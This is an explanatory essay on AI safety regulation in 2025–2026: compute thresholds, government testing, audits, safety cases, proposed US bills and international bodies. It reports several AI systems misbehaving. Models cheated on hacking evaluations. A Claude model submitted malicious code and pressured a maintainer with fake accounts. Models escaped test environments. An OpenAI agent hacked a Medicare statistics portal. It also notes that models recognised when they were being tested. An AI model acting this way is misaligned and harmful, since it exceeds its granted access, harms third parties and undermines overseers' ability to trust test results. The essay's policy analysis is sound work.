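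European officials have kept their main compute threshold but adjusted the rules around it. Guidelines issued in July 2025 deal with the lighter duties that apply to every general-purpose model. According to a comparison by the law firm Orrick, *EU Commission* (2025), the draft had suggested two signs of such a model, 10²² operations and an ability to generate text or images. The final version raised the compute figure to 10²³. A model above that figure is likely to count if it can generate language, or turn text into images or video, as another firm, Quinn Emanuel, explains. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on the duties for a systemic-risk model if its changes use more than a third of the compute that defines one, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The EU's AI Office assumed that no existing modification was that large, Pinsent Masons reports.

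New York's legislators instead simplified their test. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025, they added a separate category for distilled models that cost at least $5 million to train, but they later removed it. CSIS thinks they probably realised that developers might soon make small, powerful models without distillation.

In May 2026, CSIS counted three models in research group Epoch AI's database that were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and about fifteen with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The true numbers are probably higher, because many developers no longer publish their training compute and outsiders have to estimate it. Regulators rely largely on companies to report when a model exceeds a threshold.

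## Outside tests, audits and safety cases

Most of the rules on safety frameworks and training compute leave companies to test their own models and judge the results. Outsiders can check that work by testing a model themselves or by auditing the company's controls. A company can also write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It can then let others look for faults in the argument. By December 2026 government scientists had tested dozens of models, and six companies had agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year. OpenAI had also introduced safety cases for its own models, but almost all of these efforts depended on the companies' consent.

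### Government testing by agreement

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, and both have since dropped "safety" from their names. The British one is now the AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the government's science and technology department. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. Neither can make a company hand over a model or stop it from releasing one.

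The American and British government institutes get access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute in August 2024, and that November and December the two institutes published joint tests of one new model from each company. By the end of 2025 the British institute had studied more than 30 frontier systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Companies benefit because governments know things about weapons and hostile states that private testers do not. But a company can shorten the testing period or withdraw without breaking any law.

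Testers don't need the developer's agreement to test models that anyone can download. In 2026 AISI found that two of these models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

President Trump extended the American arrangements on 2 June 2026, seventeen months after revoking Biden's order. The new order, titled "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" (EY, *Trump administration executive action alert*, 2026), invites developers to give national security agencies up to 30 days' early access to the models most capable of hacking. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) stresses that the government cannot approve or block a launch. An earlier draft had proposed 90 days, but PPC Land reports that Trump put off signing it after objections from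 industry and from David Sacks, an investor who had advised him on AI. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the final order. This was probably because it asked for little that they had not already agreed to.

### What a government test can find

On 1 December 2026, AISI published a striking result from its tests of hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model can attack without harming anyone. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete a range representing a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, called Zero Energy, had stronger security and no deliberately planted weaknesses, so a model had to find ones that the designers did not know about.

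*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports 12 successful runs for GPT-6.2 Astra, and the median cost was $168.

The test left out protections that real networks have, since the models' safeguards against hacking were off and nobody was defending the network. A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The result therefore shows roughly what the models could do if an attacker stole them or got round their safeguards, not what an ordinary customer could make them do. AISI concluded that the result supported the "Critical" rating for cyber risk that OpenAI had given both models. AISI, a government laboratory,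 had in effect checked OpenAI's own risk rating, and none of the state laws on safety frameworks requires such a check.

Government testers have problems too. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. The same month, during one of its tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted, and it has since tightened the security of its test environment. More capable models are more important to test but also more dangerous to test, so even an institute with legal powers would need very good engineers.

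### Private regulators with a public licence

Governments struggle to hire enough of those engineers. Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, proposed a way round this in 2019 and developed it in a 2023 paper called *Regulatory Markets*. Private firms would do the regulating, under government licence:

1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
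2. It licenses private regulators that can show their methods are likely to achieve it.
3. Every company in the industry must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but can choose which one and can switch.
4. The government audits the regulators and withdraws the licence of any that fails to deliver the outcome.

Competition is supposed to produce cheaper and better methods, and the threat of losing a licence is supposed to stop regulators from competing by being lenient. This works best when the outcome is easy to count, as when a government compares accident rates after a year. A government cannot wait for an AI catastrophe to find out which regulator was too lax, so it would have to judge regulators by their procedures, and for that it would again need expert officials. Bank supervisors had the same difficulty with banks' estimates of loan risk.

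In 2025 Jerry McNerney, a Californian state senator, introduced SB 813, which proposed a similar scheme. The attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models, and certified developers would have had a defence against lawsuits over injuries or damage. The bill offered companies this reward in place of Hadfield and Clark's compulsory purchase. That would have been easier for companies to accept, but it would also have given them a reason to look for the least demanding certifier. The bill did not pass that year. States have gone further with ordinary audits, and Illinois has already passed a law requiring them.

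### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that the companies accepted. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and an internal team should check that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should then assess the monitoring again. A committee of independent directors should receive all the reports and make sure that somebody fixes the problems.

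Crises helped make the Accord possible. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed tests in which their models got into systems outside the test environment, and the Accord says that companies should prevent this. But it created no legal duties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as "police yourselves" and reports that Trump called it "morally binding". It mentions that laws or regulations might follow. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were already accepting responsibility.

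The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. The White House statement, quoted in the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, gives each company until 31 December 2026 to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have the board committee meet. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The hiring deadline is also a month before the standards are due, so some auditors may start work without knowing what they are supposed to measure.

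The design closely resembles the American rules for company accounts. After frauds at the energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made managers of listed companies assess their own financial controls, made outside auditors report on them, and put independent directors in charge of the auditors. Jay Clayton, who chairs the AI task force, used to head the agency that enforces that law, which may help explain the resemblance. Sarbanes-Oxley also set up a public board to write standards for auditors, inspect their work and punish bad audits, but the Accord has no equivalent.

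### When the audited company pays

An auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to please its client. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from credit-rating agencies, which grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Until about 1970 the agencies sold their ratings to investors, but then they began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's switched a few years before Standard & Poor's, which allowed John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after the second switch in a 2012 article. While only Moody's charged issuers, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers too in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

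The higher ratings were not necessarily wrong, since issuers may have supplied better information once they were paying. Ratings from the mortgage boom are harder to defend. The official American inquiry into the financial crisis found that Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. Bad forecasts of house prices explain much of that, but the agencies also got most of this business from a few investment banks, which could take it to another agency. Competition seems to have made ratings less reliable. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in 2011 that as a third agency, Fitch, won more business, the other two gave higher ratings that predicted default less well. This is a problem for Hadfield and Clark, whose proposal depends on the government being able to catch lenient regulators.

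AI auditors will depend even more on each client, because so few companies build frontier models. A firm that loses one of six customers loses a large part of its market. Auditors can also depend on companies for access. METR, the testing group that proposed safety frameworks, had not accepted payment for its evaluations as of 2025, but it still needed the companies' permission to study unreleased models.

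Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors regularly reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment with the state regulator that changed this system for a randomly chosen group of factories. The regulator assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. In the second year it also paid auditors more for accuracy. Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories began to pollute less.

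The United States nearly tried something similar for credit ratings. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Senator Al Franken to have a public board choose which agency gave a complex security its first rating. The final law replaced this with a study, and the financial regulator never put the plan into effect. The plan had good arguments and a crisis in its favor but, like the failed ideas compared earlier, it threatened an established business.

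Assigning auditors at random would be difficult in AI while only a few groups can do the work. A common fund and fixed fees would be easier, and AISI or CAISI could repeat a sample of each auditor's tests. OpenAI has taken some weaker steps on its own. In November 2026 it began "embedded assessments", in which four outside groups (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) examine its models and safeguards on its premises. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication. These rules are useful, but OpenAI wrote them and chose the assessors.

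### How a safety case works

A test produces a result, and an audit compares practice with a standard. In a safety case, a developer has to explain why the results mean that a system is safe. The safety case consists of a claim, the evidence, and an argument that connects them. For example, a company that wants to release a model it believes is bad at hacking would present its evidence for that claim and explain why the evidence supports it.

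| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Releasing the model will not enable an amateur to break into a well-defended network |
| Argument | Such an attack requires the skills in our test; the model lacks them; and our testers drew out everything it could do |
| Evidence | The model failed in all 60 test runs, with its safeguards off |

Setting the argument out like this helps a reviewer find its weak points. Sixty failures in a row are weaker evidence than they may seem, because a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time would still produce them with a probability of 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5 per cent. An attacker who could make 100 attempts with that model would almost certainly succeed at least once, since 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ is 99.4 per cent. To show with similar confidence that 100 attempts have less than a 1 per cent chance of producing any success, the company would need about 30,000 consecutive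 failures. At $168 a run, the median cost in the Zero Energy test, this would cost about $5 million. A large developer could afford that, but the result would apply only to the network in the test, and only if the testers had drawn out the model's full ability.

### From oil platforms to AI

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Oil companies in the North Sea had to write them only after the disaster on the Piper Alpha platform. On the night of 6 July 1988, workers there started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Fuel leaked and exploded, and 167 people died. A government inspector had visited the platform the month before and found little wrong.

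Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, thought that detailed rules and brief inspections had encouraged companies to comply without thinking about their own dangers. His report of November 1990 recommended that every operator write a safety case for its platform and have the regulator accept it. He also wanted the Health and Safety Executive to take over safety from the Department of Energy, which was also responsible for oil production. The government made both changes, and regulations on safety cases followed in 1992. Large chemical plants on land had been submitting similar reports since the 1980s, so the tool was ready when the accident made it urgent, and the law came four years later. Few of the economic cases fit Kingdon's account so closely.

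The number of accidents the new regime prevented is hard to estimate, because the industry made many other changes after Piper Alpha. Some safety cases have been worthless, and safety engineers call such documents "paper safety". In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because everyone involved assumed that a type of plane with thirty years of service must be safe. One company had written the case, and another, hired as an independent adviser, had supported it.

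Researchers brought the method to AI in 2024. That March, Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible arguments into four groups. A developer could argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it would behave well even if it could do harm, or, for very advanced systems, that trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe. Each argument becomes relevant as the one before it fails. If AISI's range is a fair guide, OpenAI could have used the first argument about attacks on a network like Zero Energy for GPT-5.6 Sol, but not for GPT-6 Astra.

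In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Marie Buhl and colleagues argued for using safety cases in company policy and regulation. AISI started a research programme on them that August and in November published a template for arguing that a model cannot carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic and Google DeepMind referred to safety cases in their frameworks. AISI was an unusually direct intermediary because its staff developed the idea inside a government that already used safety cases for reactors and oil platforms. Britain has not legally required them for AI.

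Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older field of safety engineering, think AI researchers borrowed the name and left out much of the method. In their view, most AI safety cases argue only that a finished model did nothing dangerous in tests. To show that an aircraft engine is safe, engineers point to its test results and to choices they made throughout its design to reduce known hazards. They argue that a safety case for AI should likewise begin before training, cover decisions about data and methods, and stay in use until the developer retires the model. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt worries that writing a safety case encourages people to defend a conclusion when they should be collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence. The Nimrod example suggests that Greenblatt's fear is realistic when nobody with authority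 is trying to prove the case wrong.

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models on 20 September 2026, after one of them gained limited access to the internet, and resumed on 1 October. During the pause it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. The paper called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. On 18 November, OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced safety cases and that a model now needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Because these cases start during training, they meet part of Feakins and colleagues' objection.

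### The missing evidence

A safety case for a reactor can draw on decades of failure records for valves and pumps. A new AI model has no such history. Figures from the previous model may mislead, as the jump from no successes to complete success on AISI's range shows. Developers also cannot yet point to a design feature and explain why it makes a model safe, because the model's behaviour comes from training rather than a plan an engineer could inspect.

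Good behaviour in a test is also weaker evidence than it looks. After the July incident, AISI replayed the scenario with other models. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but their output more often stated that they were being tested. A safety case would need to show whether they were better behaved or better at recognising a test. Evidence about safeguards goes out of date. In February 2026 AISI described an automated method for finding ways round the strongest defences then in use.

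More research may supply some of this evidence. A second gap is that no British or American authority has the power to reject a frontier developer's safety case. A British oil company, by contrast, cannot operate a platform until the Health and Safety Executive accepts its safety case. OpenAI reviews its own safety cases. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to strengthen the public bodies that test models before release.

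## Plans for AI regulators and committees modelled on economic institutions

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had published three plans for a federal AI regulator that could block dangerous models. Researchers and governments had also proposed international bodies that resemble the Basel Committee. The American plans lack the protection from political control that economists wanted for central banks, and the Supreme Court has made such protection very hard to add.

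### Three bills and a blueprint

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three bills would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and leave stronger state laws in force. None had become law by 4 December.

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest and least prescriptive. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House in July. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes how the July version would have worked. An under secretary of commerce would license private verifiers, much as Hadfield and Clark proposed. A developer with revenue above $5 billion that had spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years would have to hire a licensed verifier. A verifier that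 found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a full one. A company that ignored a suspension order could owe up to $10 million per violation per day, or $450 million for a single violation lasting all of a 45-day order.

Under the July version, verifiers would judge whether a company had reduced a model's catastrophic risk enough that the expected benefits outweighed it. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $10 billion. A 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage would mean an expected loss of $1 billion, so the model would pass. A 1 in 50 chance would mean an expected loss of $20 billion, so it would fail. Nobody can yet tell those two probabilities apart for a new model. Bank supervisors struggled with a much easier version of this problem under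 Basel II, even though they had years of loan records.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and private organisations would do the checking. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The June executive order gave officials no power to stop a release, but by October *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) was describing a "de facto" licensing system whose framework the administration had not published. A statute would at least let companies and the public read the rules.

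The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released a draft on 2 December. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models both before staff used them and before release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. CAISI, the federal testing centre, could also limit how fast a company's models gained abilities. Hashim and colleagues think this would let it ban fully automated AI research. They think the draft's biggest problem is its timetable, because most of its measures would start only after 18 months. In AISI's hacking tests, models took only eight months to get from the easy network to the hardest one.

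OpenAI published a plan in June 2026, which Khan (2026) reviewed clause by clause for the Institute for Security and Technology in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Under the plan, Congress would copy the common parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then override the states. CAISI would have to test each frontier model before release but could not block it, and the company could release the model if CAISI missed its deadline. The test would therefore matter only if CAISI had enough staff to finish on time.

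Khan worries mainly that companies could spend years under neither state laws nor a working federal system. Congress can cancel state laws at once, but there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or how far AI is speeding up its own development. The blueprint also leaves "severe risk" undefined, and settling a definition can take years. Four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, officials had still not decided which incidents companies must report.

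| Proposal | Who tests models | Power to stop a release | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Private verifiers | Yes, for dangerous models | Remain |
| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers | Yes, every advanced model needs approval | Remain |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators | Yes, for dangerous models | Remain |
| OpenAI blueprint | CAISI, with private annual audits | No | Overridden |

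### Why none of them copies the Fed

The president can dismiss the commerce secretary at any time, so a regulator in the Commerce Department would have little protection from the White House. The department also exists largely to promote American business, so the regulator would face the kind of conflict of interest that Lord Cullen objected to in Britain's Department of Energy.

The *Slaughter* ruling leaves Congress few ways to protect the leaders of an AI regulator from removal by the president. According to Paul, Weiss, the Court treated making rules, enforcing them and judging violations as executive power, so the president must be able to remove the people in charge. An AI regulator would do all three. AI regulation also has no historical precedent like the early national banks, on which the Fed's exception in *Cook* rests. Giving the job to the Fed would probably not work either, because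 the Chief Justice warned about new powers unconnected with monetary policy.

The Court did not rule on lower-ranking officers or civil service protections, so Congress may still be able to shield a regulator's technical staff. But in a separate opinion, Justice Neil Gorsuch questioned whether Congress would have given agencies such broad powers if it had known that presidents would control them, and suggested that courts might reconsider those grants. A law that simply required a regulator to keep AI safe could be easy to challenge on this ground.

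Congress can also protect a regulator's budget. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Great American AI Act, the draft that FRONTIER developed from, would have given CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, along with fees from verifiers and large developers. It would also have let CAISI pay technical experts more than the normal civil service scale. American bank regulators already have similar arrangements. A regulator that collects fees depends less on yearly votes in Congress and more on the companies it oversees.

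Time inconsistency gives some reason to want more independence than this. A government may sincerely promise to stop dangerous models, then find that stopping a particular one would slow the economy or help China. But the public can judge a central bank by the inflation rate, and AI safety has no similar measure. Even before the Court ruled, the case for copying the Fed was weaker than it looked, because voters would have trouble telling whether an AI regulator that Congress had protected from dismissal was doing its job.

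### Capture and delay

Supporters of a strong regulator point to the incidents of 2026. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined organisations as different as Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies in a letter asking Senate leaders for binding standards written by the government and compulsory independent audits. They argued that voluntary commitments reach only as far as companies allow, and that outsiders can't tell whether companies keep them. Rep. Sara Jacobs made a similar argument, that "no industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception," in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

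Critics doubt that a regulator would stay independent of the industry. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. AI companies have plenty of opportunities to do this. Under OpenAI's blueprint, for example, CAISI would develop its tests together with the firms it tests. Khan warns that a body which keeps revising its standards is always open to influence from "the most technically capable party before it". Public consultation and published reasons for each change would help but would slow the revisions.

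Anthropic's lobbying has raised the same suspicion. In June the company proposed a system in which the government could block or reverse releases. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make it legally harder to block a dangerous model. Opponents of the Great American AI Act similarly called it "a giveaway to the AI industry" in June, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

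A regulator might also slow useful work. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that a 1962 law requiring drug companies to prove their medicines worked had cut the number of new drugs in the United States by more than half. Other researchers dispute how much of the fall the law caused. But officials have a reason to be too cautious, since the public will blame them for approving a harmful product and may never hear about a useful one they delayed. This criticism applies more to MONITOR than to FRONTIER, because MONITOR would make every advanced model wait for approval. An official working for a commerce secretary who wanted faster growth might instead feel pressure to be less cautious.

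Khan compares the required tests and audits to a tollbooth that a start-up would reach just as it began to compete with the largest developers. FRONTIER's spending thresholds would exempt most start-ups. Under MONITOR and the SAFE draft, the burden on start-ups would depend largely on where Congress set the threshold and who paid for the tests.

Some of FRONTIER's supporters think private verifiers would avoid both capture and delay. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes this approach, says in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that AI is hard to measure and moves too fast for fixed rules. He says competing verifiers should be accountable for "real-world outcomes". The history of credit ratings is a warning against relying on competition. FRONTIER's July version at least required a yearly report to Congress on whether verifiers were still independent of the industry. Khan suggests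 that, with about five frontier developers to check, government testers might be faster and more independent.

### A Basel Committee for AI

In 2023 the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a "Geotechnology Stability Board" in *Foreign Affairs*. They modelled it on the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries set up in 2009 to coordinate their financial regulators. The new board would watch for AI risks that could destabilise the world, and would help governments respond together. Like the Financial Stability Board, it could recommend rules but not impose them.

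The same year, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a tougher plan, in which an international organisation would set minimum standards and certify countries that enforced them on their own AI developers. Member countries would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries AI chips. The Basel rules spread partly through a similar threat of exclusion. But the import ban would be harder to enforce, because customs officers would struggle to find out whether a foreign AI model had helped to design a car part, whereas bank supervisors can easily see where a bank has its headquarters.

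The closest existing equivalent to the early Basel Committee is a network of government AI institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, Britain and Japan but not China. The members began testing the same models together to find out why their results differed, and in late 2025 they renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Like the first Basel supervisors, they are technical officials who compare methods and make no binding rules. But the Basel supervisors could give orders to banks in their own countries, while the British and American institutes, AISI and CAISI, cannot give orders to AI developers.

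American security policy could also limit the network's work. CSIS reports that on 12 June 2026 the government barred anyone who was not an American citizen from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Conner noted in October that nobody outside the administration knew whether its unpublished framework prevented companies from sharing models with other governments. But AISI published tests of OpenAI's newest models in December, so at least some sharing continues.

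Political leaders made several attempts at broader agreement in late 2026:

- The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on 9 November, promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that month, in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, that six countries and ten companies had joined, including France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not. The Call has no deadlines or common risk limits.
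- The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked governments on 23 November to agree a global framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*.
- Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced it on 30 November in *We need to draw a line in the sand*.
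- The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents in September, Axios reported that month. After the two presidents met in November, Donald Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front*.

### Whether AI has what Basel had

The Basel Accord became possible after the United States and Britain, which controlled access to the two main financial centres, agreed on terms. Power over AI is at least as concentrated, because American and Chinese companies build nearly all the most capable models. But the United States and China are rivals, while the United States and Britain were allies with similar banking rules. Excluding a foreign company from a market also works less well than it did in banking, because anyone can download a Chinese model once its developer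 has published it, whereas a foreign bank needed a licence to open in New York.

Basel also had a measure that supervisors in every country could calculate. CSIS finds that AI rules in different places now share four requirements: write a safety framework, publish it, assess the risks and take steps to reduce them. The rules agree much less on what counts as a serious danger. American bills generally define a catastrophe as more than 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, whereas the EU also includes harm to people's rights and the environment. Training compute is a common measure, but two models trained with the same amount can differ greatly in what they can do.

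Companies' support for equal rules is easier to find. The Office of Rep. Whitesides reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed Pacing the Frontier, a July statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI research. Signing committed them to nothing, but it suggests that many would accept limits that also applied to their rivals. American bankers took a similar position in the 1980s, after Congress imposed a capital standard on them. If Congress passed one of the three AI bills, American developers would have a stronger reason to press for a common standard abroad.

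Common rules can also spread a mistake to everyone who follows them, as the critics of Basel II warned about banks' risk models. If every institute in the network used the same tests, developers would learn to pass them, and a danger the tests missed could go unnoticed everywhere.

### Permits for computing power

A market in AI permits would need a quantity to cap. Training compute is the obvious candidate, but a fixed cap on it would become weaker every year as training methods improved. The SAFE draft would let CAISI limit the inputs used to develop frontier models, which could work as a cap for each company, but without trading.

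## Carriers, crises and credibility in AI safety policy

AI safety proposals now have much of what helped economic ideas become law, including well-funded advocates, sympathetic legislators and, since the summer of 2026, a series of alarming incidents. But experts still disagree about how urgent the danger is, and nobody has a measurement like the inflation rate that would show whether a safety policy was working.

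### The network and its critics

The people who carry these proposals fit Haas's idea of an epistemic community fairly well. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska et al., 2024) applies the term to overlapping groups interested in existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) and effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good). It examines four activities that hold these groups together: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. A student might join through a reading group, take a job at an AI company and keep following the same forums. Other members work in universities and policy organisations, so the community's ideas reach governments by several routes.

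Researchers in "AI ethics" also worry about AI, but they concentrate on harms that existing systems already cause, and observers often describe them and the AI safety community as opponents. A minister seeking expert advice may therefore hear quite different things depending on whom they ask. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) reports that the editors of a special issue of the journal *First Monday* argued that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what researchers can say in mainstream computer science publications.

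Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that safety researchers escaped academia's drawbacks by building their own intellectual world, but may have lost some of academia's strengths. They probably lost familiar signals, such as journals and professorships, that help officials judge work they cannot check themselves.

The network's money has attracted more attention than its ideas. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the non-profit Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards focusing on speculative catastrophes and adopting licensing rules that suited the largest companies.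 Horizon says that it is nonpartisan and does not tell fellows what to support. Open Philanthropy did have ties to the industry. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Holden Karnofsky, who ran it then, later joined Anthropic.

AI companies and their executives are funding both sides of the argument over regulation, though its opponents appear to have more to spend. Leading the Future, a political fund launched in August 2025, raised $125 million that year from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its leaders say they want one national set of rules instead of conflicting state laws. The first candidate it opposed was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act and was running for Congress. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, part of a campaign that ARI's president, Brad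 Carson, helped start.

Advocates with a stake in the result were common in economics too. Private donors paid for Project 88, and the central bank governors on the Delors Committee recommended more power for institutions like their own. Their interests did not make them wrong, but governments could also hear from economists who had no stake. Independent advice is harder to find in AI because companies employ so many of the people who understand the newest models.

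The bigger difference from economics is in who holds office. Gordon Brown and Roger Douglas could commit their governments, and President Bush could put a cap on sulphur into his own bill. The most effective insiders in AI safety have been state legislators such as Scott Wiener, who returned with a second bill after the governor vetoed his first. Two sponsors of that first bill, Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, have since turned to Washington, signing the September 2026 letter to Senate leaders from Americans for Responsible Innovation and others. But the president, who has the most authority over federal AI policy, has preferred voluntary agreements.

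### What the incidents of 2026 changed

Australia provides the clearest case of an incident leading to a policy. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it hacked a statistics portal run for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released to parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI recorded the breach internally by 12 August but did not report it until 10 September, when it emailed an address meant for tips from the public. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days later.

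Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the breach in a speech at the United Nations, according to Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (2026). On 10 November he announced that Australia would create an AI safety regulator in response, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). Frontier developers would have to meet legal security standards and quickly tell the government when a model behaved in ways they had not intended. The government also accepted 18 recommendations from an official review. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) explains that one of them was to consider making it a crime for a developer not to take reasonable steps to stop its model from doing harm.

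Albanese had other reasons to act, though. *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the government was already preparing AI laws for 2027 and talking more forcefully about regulation before the breach became public. *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (Pearlman, 2026) also presents the breach as support for an existing campaign. The breach probably changed the content of the plan more than the decision to have one. Albanese had complained to OpenAI's chief executive about being told late, and the proposed duties now include rapid notification.

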